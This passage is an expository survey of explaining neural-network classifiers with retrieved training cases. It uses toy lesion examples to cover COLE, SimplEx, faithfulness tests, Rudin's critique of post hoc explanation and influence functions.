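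These weights are global, meaning they are the same for every query. A feature can matter in one region and not in another, so local weights, computed separately for each query, may describe the network better. In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham computed local weights by randomly changing the query's features, running each altered version through the network, and fitting a linear model to the outputs. They used the linear model's coefficients as the weights for the search. Ribeiro and colleagues later popularized a very similar procedure, called LIME, to show which features mattered rather than to retrieve cases.

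In what Keane and Kenny called a "twin system", a network and a nearest-neighbour system run side by side on the same data. The network makes the predictions and passes a description of what it has learnt, usually a set of weights, to the nearest-neighbour system, which explains the predictions. The definition leaves out systems in which a network improves the features and the neighbours then make the prediction. Out of 1,102 search results, they read 90 papers in full and found 34 that described true twin systems, 21 of them distinct. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had tested the explanations adequately on users.

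Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed searching by contributions. In a linear model with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the contribution of feature $j$ to the output is the feature times its weight, so each case has a contribution vector

$$c(x) = (w_1 x_1,\; w_2 x_2,\; \dots,\; w_n x_n).$$

The method, called COLE ("contributions oriented local explanations"), then retrieves the training cases whose contribution vectors are nearest to the query's.

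The toy head has weights 1 and 0, so the query's contribution vector is (2.0, 0). The distances to the five training cases become 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5, and their order does not change. A sixth case, F, a malignant lesion at (2.1, 2.5), shows the difference.

| Training case | Label | Straight-line distance | Rank | Contribution distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
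| B | benign | 0.36 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| C | malignant | 0.72 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 |
| D | malignant | 1.12 | 4 | 1.00 | 5 |
| F | malignant | 1.50 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 |
| E | benign | 1.58 | 6 | 1.50 | 6 |

F moves from fifth place to first, because it differs from the query only in a number the head does not use. The three nearest cases are now F, A and B, and two of the three are still benign. Weighting cannot remove A and B, because they are close to the query on the one number that determines the prediction.

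Searching for training cases with similar contributions can distinguish cases that a search by score would treat as the same. The head in the first toy example multiplied pigment by 0.5 and the ruler by 1.5. A lesion at (1, 3) therefore gets contributions of 0.5 and 4.5, while a lesion at (10, 0) gets 5 and 0. Both have a malignant score of 5, but the first score comes mainly from the ruler and the second entirely from pigment. Their contribution vectors are 6.4 apart.

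With a linear head, COLE weights features globally. The difference between two contributions is $w_j(x_j - q_j)$, where $q$ is the query, so each feature is scaled by the same weight for every query. The weighting becomes local only when the part of the network between the chosen features and the output is non-linear. For such networks, Kenny and Keane computed the contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, three existing techniques that divide a network's output among its features. COLE therefore has the weaknesses of whichever technique supplies the contributions, and Poché and colleagues cite doubts about whether techniques of this family capture a network's internal process.

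To compare weightings, Kenny and Keane let the neighbours vote on each test case, as in an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and counted how often the vote matched the network's prediction. In the toy example with $k = 1$, the unweighted search returns A and disagrees with the network, whereas the contribution search returns F and agrees. Their first experiment compared seven methods using simple networks on benchmark data. The three global methods were sensitivity, connection weights, and a method that shifts each feature by 20% and records the effect. The other four were a local linear model in the style of Nugent and Cunningham, which Kenny and Keane built with LIME's code, and COLE with each of the three contribution techniques. The second experiment used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

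COLE performed best. The local linear model was not appreciably better than the popular global methods, which is surprising given the argument for local weights. Agreement with the network is a rather lenient measure, though, because two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. A search that discarded every case the network assigns to another class would agree with the network every time without any weighting. High agreement is a reason to prefer one weighting over another, but it is weak evidence that the retrieved cases resemble the query in the respects that affected the network's output.

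For images, the evidence that the cases were good explanations was qualitative. In one example, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieved training images that looked like 6s but were labeled "0". Retrieved cases are probably most useful to a developer when, as here, they suggest a specific fault in the training data that someone can check. Retrieving these images does not establish whether they caused the error. That would require knowing how the network would have classified the 6 if it had been trained without them.

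### Rebuilding the embedding from examples

A ranked list gives no indication of how well the cases on it, taken together, account for the query. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, address this with SimplEx, which rebuilds the query's embedding as a weighted mixture of other cases' embeddings. The user chooses a set of $C$ reference cases, called the corpus, with embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_C$. SimplEx then finds the mixture

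$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} w_i z_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{C} w_i = 1,$$

that lies closest to the query's embedding $z$. The weights show how much each case contributes to the reconstruction. The distance that remains, $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert$, is the corpus residual, and it shows how much of the query the corpus leaves unexplained.

The method requires a linear head, because then the score of a mixture of embeddings is the same mixture of their individual scores. The weights that rebuild the embedding therefore also rebuild the prediction. For a classifier that ends in a softmax, this holds for the scores before the softmax.

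In the original five-case archive, SimplEx can rebuild the query exactly, as about 80% A, 11% C and 9% D. If the malignant score is the first number minus 1.9, a positive score means "malignant", and A scores −0.1, C 0.7 and D 1.1. Weighted by their shares, these scores contribute about −0.08, 0.08 and 0.10, which add up to the query's score of 0.10. The mixture explains the apparent contradiction in the list of neighbours. The query mostly resembles a benign lesion, but small shares of two clearly malignant ones are enough to take it over the threshold.

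A different mixture, of about 71% B, 26% D and 3% E, also reproduces the query exactly and has the same score of 0.10. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition may not be unique. A doctor who sees "80% A" could easily take it for a fact about the network, even though this other mixture contains no A.

The residual is informative when the query lies outside the region the corpus covers. For a lesion at (4.0, 0.5), the best mixture of the five cases is D alone, which leaves a residual of 1.0. The head scores this lesion 2.1 and D 1.1. An ordinary neighbour list would also put D first, but a doctor who saw only the picture could not tell that even the closest case in the archive is far from the new one.

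Crabbé and colleagues tested the reconstructions on two networks. The first predicted death from prostate cancer, with records of 240,486 American patients and a corpus of 100 patients. The second recognised handwritten digits, with 70,000 images and a corpus of 1,000. They scored each method by $R^2$, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always giving the average. They compared SimplEx with two simpler methods that average the embeddings of the $K$ nearest neighbours, one equally and the other with more weight on closer cases. In the toy example, the equal average of A, B and C is (2.03, 1.20), which is 0.20 away from the query.

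SimplEx gave the most accurate reconstructions on both tasks, with $R^2$ close to 1 for the embedding and for the output. Its accuracy levelled off at about five cases. The nearest-neighbour averages improved up to a small $K$ and then got steadily worse, because they had to give every added neighbour some weight, even an irrelevant one, whereas SimplEx could give it none. This is a practical reason not to use the same number of neighbours for every patient. The representer theorem method, which expresses predictions as sums over training cases, did far worse, with an average $R^2$ of about −7 on the digits and −66 million on the cancer data. The comparison is probably unfair, since this method normally sums over the whole training set and here had only the corpus.

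SimplEx also addresses the complaint that a retrieved photograph does not indicate what it has in common with the query. It starts from a baseline input $x^0$, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into a corpus case $x^c$. Along the way it adds up how far each feature moves the embedding:

$$j_i^c = (x_i^c - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x^0 + t(x^c - x^0)} dt.$$

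Crabbé and colleagues call the result the integrated Jacobian. It is a movement in the embedding space for feature $i$ of case $c$. SimplEx then measures how much of that movement points from the baseline towards the query. If the reconstruction is exact, these amounts, weighted by each case's share of the mixture, add up to 1, so a pixel with a weighted amount of 0.03 accounts for 3% of the distance from the baseline to the query. A negative value means the pixel moves the embedding away from the query.

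To check these values, the researchers blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in a corpus of 500 digit images and measured how much the residual grew for 100 test images. Blacking out a few of these pixels increased the residual more than blacking out pixels chosen by integrated gradients, but the two methods had about the same effect with more pixels. The early advantage is expected because integrated gradients ranks pixels by their effect on the output, while the test measures damage to the embedding.

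SimplEx's corpus doesn't have to be the training set, so a hospital can use the method even if the developer keeps the training data private, and doctors can ask for explanations in terms of patients they know. Crabbé and colleagues explored this with the American cancer model and records of 10,086 British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. They mixed 100 British and 100 American test patients, rebuilt each from an American corpus and sorted them by residual. The British patients were concentrated at the top of the list, and sorting by residual identified them better than sorting by the error of either neighbour average. No method separated the groups completely, because some American patients resembled the British ones.

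Crabbé and colleagues then imagined an American doctor and a British doctor, each with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country that included the model's prediction and the true outcome for every patient. For one British patient whom the model had misclassified, both corpora returned mostly patients whom it had also misclassified, which would make either doctor suspicious. For another misclassified British patient, the American corpus returned very similar patients whom the model had classified correctly, which would have reassured the doctor about a wrong prediction. The most heavily weighted patient in the British corpus was one the model had also misclassified, which would have cast doubt on the prediction. The researchers present the two patients as typical, but two examples cannot establish how often a local corpus would reveal an error.

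## What retrieved neighbours can and cannot guarantee

Adding neighbour retrieval to a trained classifier cannot make it less accurate, because the search does not change the classifier's predictions. The retrieved cases are also real patients with recorded diagnoses.

People can also check that the displayed training cases are the nearest to the new one in this layer of the network, by this distance measure. Anyone with the encoder, the archive and the measure can repeat the search and get the same list. Outsiders often lack the archive, though. Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, points out that the training data may be unavailable by the time someone wants an explanation, or too private to show. Even a record without a name can identify a patient through a combination of details such as birth date and location.

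A heading such as "similar cases" doesn't specify the layer or similarity measure used to retrieve the examples, so readers are likely to assume a stronger claim than retrieval guarantees. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) spells out that claim: the model classifies a picture as a cat because similar pictures in its training data were also cats.

### Two heads with the same neighbours

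The five training lesions from the retrieval example are enough to prove this. The query had the embedding (2.0, 1.0), and the head output "malignant" whenever the first number exceeded 1.9. Raising that threshold to 2.1 and changing nothing else would change the output for this query but leave its retrieved neighbours the same.

| Lesion | First number | Diagnosis | Threshold 1.9 | Threshold 2.1 |
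|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | benign | benign | benign |
| B | 1.7 | benign | benign | benign |
| C | 2.6 | malignant | malignant | malignant |
| D | 3.0 | malignant | malignant | malignant |
| E | 0.5 | benign | benign | benign |
| Query | 2.0 | unknown | malignant | benign |

Both heads classify all five training lesions correctly. The search uses only the embeddings, so under either head the three nearest lesions are A, B and C, at distances of 0.20, 0.36 and 0.72. Yet the two heads give different predictions for the query. The neighbours therefore do not determine the prediction, even when we also know their labels and distances and that the classifier gets all of them right.

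The same problem arises with thresholds other than 1.9 and 2.1. Any threshold from 1.8 up to just below 2.6 fits the training lesions, so for every query whose first number lies between 1.8 and 2.6, there are two heads that fit those lesions but disagree on the query. Weighting the search by contributions does not help in this example either, because the contributions leave out the threshold.

Conversely, two models can make identical predictions but retrieve different neighbours. Suppose the archive again includes lesion F, a malignant case at (2.1, 2.5), and a second encoder produces the same embeddings except that it divides the second number by ten. The head does not use that number, so no prediction changes. But F moves from fifth place to first, at a distance of 0.18, and replaces the benign lesion A at the top of the screen. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026)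 proves that, under certain conditions, two models with identical output probabilities must have the same embeddings up to a reversible linear transformation. Such a transformation can stretch some directions more than others, which can change which neighbours are nearest.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, as neighbour retrieval can. The assumption is debatable, because two programs can reach the same answers through different computations, but the two-threshold proof doesn't depend on it.

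In real networks too, the head's boundary can vary while the embeddings stay fixed. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, froze several image and text encoders and trained multiple linear heads on each, varying the starting weights and the penalty on large weights. For each test case, they moved the embedding step by step towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius, and recorded whether the prediction changed. The results differed between heads, even though accuracy was nearly the same. Because the encoders were frozen, a search on their embeddings would have returned the same neighbours for every head.

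Their work also suggests a remedy. They estimate how far a case lies from the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest scores, $g(z)$, by the rate at which that gap changes as the embedding moves:

$$d(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert}.$$

The query lies 0.1 from the boundary under both heads, on the malignant side for one and the benign side for the other. A doctor who saw that distance beside the neighbours would know that the boundary is closer to the query than the nearest case is.

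Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a precise way to describe what the neighbours leave out. They start with all the decision functions the model might have and keep those that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. An explanation that eliminates no function in the second step is trivial. To be informative, it must leave a less complex set of functions, meaning one less able to fit random labels. They prove that several popular methods fail this standard unless the model is already known to be simple or stable.

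They do not analyse retrieval, but their definition applies to it. Suppose the doctor knows the encoder and knows that the head is a threshold on the first number. The answer "malignant" shows that the threshold is below 2.0. The list of neighbours does not narrow this range further, because it would be the same for any threshold. Printing the classifier's prediction beside each neighbour does help. If the classifier calls A benign, the threshold is at least 1.8, which leaves the range from 1.8 to 2.0. A's recorded diagnosis alone would not establish this, because a classifier can get a training case wrong.

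Nearness also does not show that a case affected training. A hospital can add a patient's case to the archive after training, and the search may return that case first. Finding out which cases shaped the model requires estimating each training case's influence.

### Measuring consistency and sufficiency

The proof shows that neighbours and predictions can come apart, but it doesn't show how often they do. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat consistency and sufficiency as probabilities, so that an explanation method can have more or less of each. In their example, a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another picture with the explanation "contains a zebra" also gets the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the same probability for any picture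 with a zebra in it, including one that the system explains by a baobab tree. Writing $\hat{y}(x)$ for the prediction and $e(x)$ for the explanation,

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big),$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big),$$

where $x'$ is a random case from the population that the classifier will meet in use. Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

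Suppose the screen shows only the nearest case, and A is the nearest case for ten of a clinic's lesions. Seven of them have first numbers below 1.9, and the other three, including the query, have first numbers between 1.9 and 2.1. With the threshold at 1.9, the classifier classifies seven as benign and three as malignant, so the consistency is 0.7 for each benign lesion and 0.3 for each malignant one. The average over the ten is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, which is poor, since the lowest possible average with two classes is 0.5. With the threshold at 2.1, all ten are classified as benign and the consistency is 1. The retrieval is identical both times, so consistency depends on the search, the head and the patients together.

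Sufficiency requires a rule for when a stored case applies to a new one. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two such rules. Under the first, a case applies only to inputs for which it is the nearest stored case. Sufficiency then equals consistency, but checking whether a case applies requires searching the archive. Under the second, a case applies to every input within a fixed distance, so checking requires only measuring the distance between the two. If that distance is 0.3, A applies to the query. If new lesions fill the circle around A evenly, the head with the threshold at 1.9 classifies about 29% of them as malignant, so A has a sufficiency of about 0.29 as an explanation of the answer "malignant". The head with the threshold at 2.1 classifies every lesion in the circle as benign, so A has a sufficiency of 1 as an explanation of the answer "benign".

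A developer has to estimate these scores from a sample, which works only if explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a system that scores 1 from one that scores 0.5. One method they tried highlighted every word of a film review. It was perfectly consistent by definition, but its estimated consistency was 0 because no two reviews shared an explanation.

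Lists of neighbours are likely to have this problem. The largest archive that Tschandl and colleagues used has 16,691 photographs, which allow about 775 billion sets of three, so few patients will get exactly the same three. A developer can group the lists, but the score then no longer concerns the particular patients on the screen. Counting only the diagnoses, for example, leaves four possible results for three neighbours and two classes.

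The scores also change with the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split income records into two groups with different proportions of high earners, the most consistent method for one group was not the most consistent for the other. A hospital that buys a retrieval system should therefore measure consistency on its own patients.

### Hiding disagreement

A display that shows only cases from the predicted class makes the disagreement between the two heads much harder to notice. With the threshold at 1.9, the filter keeps C and D, both malignant, as before. At 2.1, it keeps A, B and E, all benign. Every case on each screen matches the predicted class, even though the two predictions for the same lesion are opposite.

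The filter can also select cases further from the query. The method in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) chooses neighbours partly for how well they represent the predicted class. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect predictions, its neighbours were at an average distance of 6.87 from the query, compared with 4.92 for ordinary nearest neighbours. More typical cases may be easier to interpret, but they are less similar to the patient.

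Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the same danger with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Researchers often show these maps only for the correct class. For one picture of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A reader who saw only the husky map would think it explained the label.

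### Rudin's argument against post hoc explanation

Rudin's wider argument against post hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions has three premises:

1. An explanation that was perfectly faithful to a model would equal the model, and nobody would need the original any more.
2. Any other explanation is wrong about the model for some inputs.
3. High-stakes decisions should not rest on explanations that may be wrong.

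Rudin concludes that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the opaque model's behaviour, and the argument against that kind of explanation is strong. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even where the two agree, they may use different features. Models that predict reoffending usually use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the American data Rudin discusses. An imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race alone. A defendant who relied on it would conclude that race was the reason for the prediction, although the original model never used race.

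Each of Rudin's premises applies differently to retrieval because retrieval is not a second model. A list of neighbours makes no predictions, so it could never equal or replace the classifier, however accurate the list was. An incomplete statement can also be true for every input. "The head uses only the first number" is true of the toy classifier, although it omits the threshold, and "A, B and C are nearest in this layer" is true in the same way. The stronger claim that the classifier answered "malignant" because of A, B and C can be false, and Rudin's second premise does hold for that claim.

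The third premise hardly affects the literal statement, which is always true but too weak to support a diagnosis. A doctor who relies on the stronger claim is in much the same position that Rudin warns about. In the experiments by Hanawa and colleagues, the nearest training case in the last hidden layer had the predicted class about 88% of the time, close to the 90% in Rudin's example. Unlike in Rudin's example, the doctor can see which cases have a different label from the prediction, unless a filter has removed them. But a matching label doesn't make the stronger claim true. With the threshold at 2.1, A and the query are both benign, but the head does not use A.

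Rudin suggests calling many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Similarly, retrieved examples would be more accurately described as "cases with the nearest embeddings" than as an "explanation", which implies more than closeness between embeddings.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used by American courts that takes more than 130 factors. This evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better than earlier methods and that interpretability is harder to define, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

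### Replies and a harsher verdict

Lipton had raised a problem with this conclusion two years earlier. Developers who insist on transparent models to win doctors' trust may end up with less accurate ones, which conflicts with the longer-term aim of improving health care. He still expects anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to state its objective and show evidence that it meets that objective. He also warns that explanations optimised to satisfy users can become plausible but misleading, as when institutions disguise discrimination in admissions by citing "leadership" or "originality". Filtering neighbours to make users more comfortable carries a mild form of this risk.

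Madsen and colleagues suggest that the choice between intrinsic and post hoc explanations may depend on whether someone can check what an explanation implies. Intrinsic explanations may be preferable for critical applications, while post hoc ones suit work such as drug discovery, where researchers test each hypothesis by experiment. By that standard, retrieval suits a developer looking for mislabelled training images better than a doctor who must decide on surgery today without such a check. Madsen and colleagues also agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence, so the models Rudin prefers must pass the same faithfulness tests as any post hoc method.

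Some philosophers think the critics demand too much. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even when these do not match how the experts reached their judgements. They argue that a doctor who can predict how a model's output will change with its input understands the model in a useful way, whether or not the explanation replicates the model's reasoning. This defence is weaker for neighbours than for methods that show what would change an output, because a doctor who knows only the neighbours cannot tell which of the two heads is in use, and so cannot predict the answer for the query.

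*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an approximation keeps its value if people know where it departs from the model. Retrieval can meet this condition better than most methods because the search always uses the encoder and leaves out the head, though someone still has to tell the doctor about this omission. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends the claim that such explanations help people grasp connections within a subject, but rejects the stronger claim that they show why the model gave its output. Retrieved neighbours fit the weaker claim well because they show a connection between the new patient and earlier ones.

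Dodge would abandon explanation by training cases for most classifiers because he considers these explanations sound (containing nothing false) for few models besides k-nearest-neighbour classifiers. Such classifiers are rare in practice, accounting for at most 3.3% of submissions, judging by a 2021 survey from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions.

Part of Dodge's evidence comes from an earlier study of reoffending predictions, in which a program showed users how many people in the training data had exactly the same features as the defendant and how many of them had reoffended. In 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. He attributes the problem to choosing neighbours without regard to the decision boundary. A small distance that makes no difference to the answer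 far from the boundary can reverse it close to the boundary. He prefers explanations that give the change that would reverse the answer, which for the toy query with the threshold at 1.9 is lowering the first number by 0.1.

The criticism of the boundary is right, and the two-threshold proof is an example of it. Whether a display of neighbours is sound depends on what it is used to show. The count of identical defendants was true in every case, including the 16% where it did not support the prediction. Saying that the neighbours are close to the input is sound for any classifier, but offering them as the reason for an answer is sound only if the classifier computed the answer from them.

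### Testing whether neighbours reflect the model

One common test checks whether the classifier treats a case and its neighbours alike. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) measures this by local agreement, the average share of the $k$ nearest neighbours that get the same predicted class as the case itself:

$$\text{LocAgree}_k = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)\big],$$

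where $T$ is the set of test cases and $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. With $k = 3$, the toy query contributes one third if the threshold is 1.9 and two thirds if it is 2.1. Across twelve datasets, using a simple probabilistic classifier, local agreement stayed high but tended to fall as $k$ grew, because wider neighbourhoods are more likely to cross a boundary. A high average is only modest evidence of faithfulness. If most cases lie far from any boundary, many different distance measures will find neighbours with the same predicted class.

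A second test replaces the network's weights with random ones. Hanawa and colleagues trained networks and simpler models on six datasets of images, text and tables. For 500 test cases at a time, they ranked the training cases by similarity, first with the trained model and then with an untrained one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure depends little on what the model learnt. They also checked whether the nearest training case had the predicted class. Finally, they merged the original classes at random into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the nearest training case came from the same original class as the test case. If a model classifies a cat as an "animal", the retrieved example should preferably be another cat rather than a frog.

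| Similarity measure | Random weights | Same class as prediction | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw input | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Straight-line distance, all hidden layers | Failed | 85% | 69% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87% | 74% |
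| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

Searching the last hidden layer, the usual choice, passes the randomisation test. Searching all the hidden layers fails it, because the rankings from trained and untrained models had a correlation above 0.7 on two of the datasets. The last-layer result shows that the search depends on the model's weights, but not that it depends on all of them. Randomising only the head changes neither the embeddings nor the ranking, so the test does not detect the failure that the two-threshold proof demonstrates.

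The gradients in the last row describe how training on a case would change the model's weights. This measure was the only one to do well on every test, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. They use a linear model to show why it nearly always returns examples from the predicted class. The similarity contains a factor that compares the errors on the two cases. With two classes, that factor is 1 if the training label matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't, so the measure largely filters out examples from the other class. Hanawa and colleagues treat agreement on the class as a test of plausibility, meant to avoid explanations that look illogical to users.

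Another possible test is to train a second model on shuffled labels and compare its explanations with those of the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, found reports of this test only for explanations that score input features, but notes that researchers could extend it to examples. Applied to retrieved neighbours, the test would show whether the embedding reflects how inputs relate to diagnoses or mainly how the photographs look overall.

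### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Different tests can rank the same methods in opposite order, so a developer's choice of method may depend on which test they look at. In the table above, cosine over all hidden layers returns the predicted class slightly less often than cosine over the last layer, but finds the same original class more often. It also fails the randomisation test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that criteria can disagree even when they are all meant to measure faithfulness. They study explanations that score or select parts of the input. One criterion, usually called sufficiency, removes everything except the selected part and counts a small drop in the model's score as good. It differs from the probability that Dasgupta and colleagues define under the same name. Another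 criterion, comprehensiveness, removes only the selected part and counts a large drop as good.

Suppose a classifier reads a note that lists ulceration, bleeding and rapid growth, and gives melanoma a probability of 0.90. One explanation selects ulceration and another selects bleeding.

| Selected finding | Probability with only this finding | Drop | Probability without this finding | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
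| Ulceration | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Bleeding | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Ulceration scores higher on sufficiency because that finding alone preserves more of the probability, while bleeding scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the probability more. Both calculations are correct, since ulceration is fairly strong evidence by itself and bleeding matters mainly in combination with rapid growth.

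Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which measures how well importance scores predict the changes in output when the input changes. They then write eight published criteria in a common form. The criteria differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they count as a favourable response from the model, and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a highlighted word or a list of scores does not specify one. Whoever uses the explanation has to decide what claim it stands for before choosing a criterion to test that claim.

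When American lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice that accurately describes the factors they considered. A list of three similar applicants whom the lender also refused would probably not satisfy this rule, because it names no factors.

Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion also applies to retrieved examples, which they do not cover, because the same three photographs can have captions that make quite different claims. If the claim is only that these lesions have the nearest embeddings, repeating the search tests it completely. If the claim is that the classifier gives such lesions the same answer, the developer needs to measure consistency on the clinic's own patients. If the claim is that the classifier learnt its answer from these lesions, the developer needs evidence of how the prediction would change without them in the training data.

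## Cases that shaped the model, as opposed to cases that resemble the input

The training cases nearest to an input are not always the ones that shaped the classifier's answer, as a duplicated record shows. This example adds a malignant lesion, G, at (2.1, 1.0) to the five lesions from the retrieval example, and a clerk has entered G twice. If training sets the head's threshold halfway between the highest first number among the benign lesions (1.8, for A) and the lowest among the malignant ones (2.1, for G), the threshold is 1.95.

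| Training data | Threshold | Prediction for the query at (2.0, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| All seven records | 1.95 | malignant |
| One copy of G removed | 1.95 | malignant |
| Both copies of G removed | 2.20 | benign |

The two copies of G are the query's nearest neighbours, at a distance of 0.10. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both reverses the answer. Most real training procedures would shift the weights slightly if one copy were removed, but several photographs of the same mole would still mask one another's influence.

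Resemblance and influence are related. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) retrained a language classifier after removing the tenth of the training cases that their search retrieved most often. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed cases at random. This result describes the average effect of removing a large group of cases, so it can't justify a caption about three particular lesions.

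### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining. A developer trains the model on all $n$ cases, removes case $i$, trains again and compares the two models on the test case $t$. Removing one case among thousands rarely changes the predicted class, so researchers usually compare the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\Delta_i = L_t(\hat\theta_{-i}) - L_t(\hat\theta).$$

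The model's weights are $\hat\theta$ after training on every case and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ after training on every case except $i$. If $\Delta_i$ is positive, the model does worse on the test case without case $i$, so case $i$ was helpful. If $\Delta_i$ is negative, case $i$ was harmful.

Retraining the model once for every training case is rarely practical. For the archive of 16,691 skin photographs, it would take nearly two years if each run lasted an hour. A single run per case may also not be enough. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and a single comparison may mostly measure that difference. For one check, *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random starting points. Testing the removal of just 50 text passages from a training set of 1,024 took 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a language model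 that is tiny by current standards.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates $\Delta_i$ without retraining. They calculate how the trained weights would start to move if case $i$ counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing it completely:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_t(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\hat\theta).$$

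From right to left, which is the order of the reasoning, the terms are:

- $\nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$, the gradient of the loss on the training case, gives the rate at which that loss changes with each weight. It measures how hard the case pulls on the weights. At the end of training the pulls of all the cases cancel out, so removing one leaves an imbalance.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the average training loss. It converts the imbalance into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions where the other cases offer little resistance.
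- $\nabla L_t(\hat\theta)$, the gradient of the loss on the test case, converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

A model with a single weight, $\theta$, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each lesion's embedding is one number, $x$, and its score is $\theta x$. The target is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, and the loss is half the squared error. For the four training lesions below, the best weight is 0.5 and the Hessian, the average of $x^2$, is 2.5. The test lesion is malignant and has $x = 1$, so its score is 0.5 and the gradient of its loss is −0.5.

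| Training lesion | $x$ | Diagnosis | Score | Gradient | Estimated $\Delta_i$ | $\Delta_i$ from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.026 |
| 2 | 1 | malignant | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
| 3 | 2 | malignant | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | malignant | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For lesion 1, the estimate is $\frac{1}{4} \times (-0.5) \times \frac{1}{2.5} \times 0.5 = -0.025$, which is close to the result of retraining. Lesions 1 and 2 have the same embedding as the test lesion, so a neighbour search would rank them equally, even though one is harmful and the other helpful. Lesions 3 and 4 have no influence because the model already fits them perfectly.

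Training cases from the test case's own class can harm a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the harmful training images for a 7 were themselves 7s. These images differed so much from the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of their influence formula, every 7 wrongly appeared helpful.

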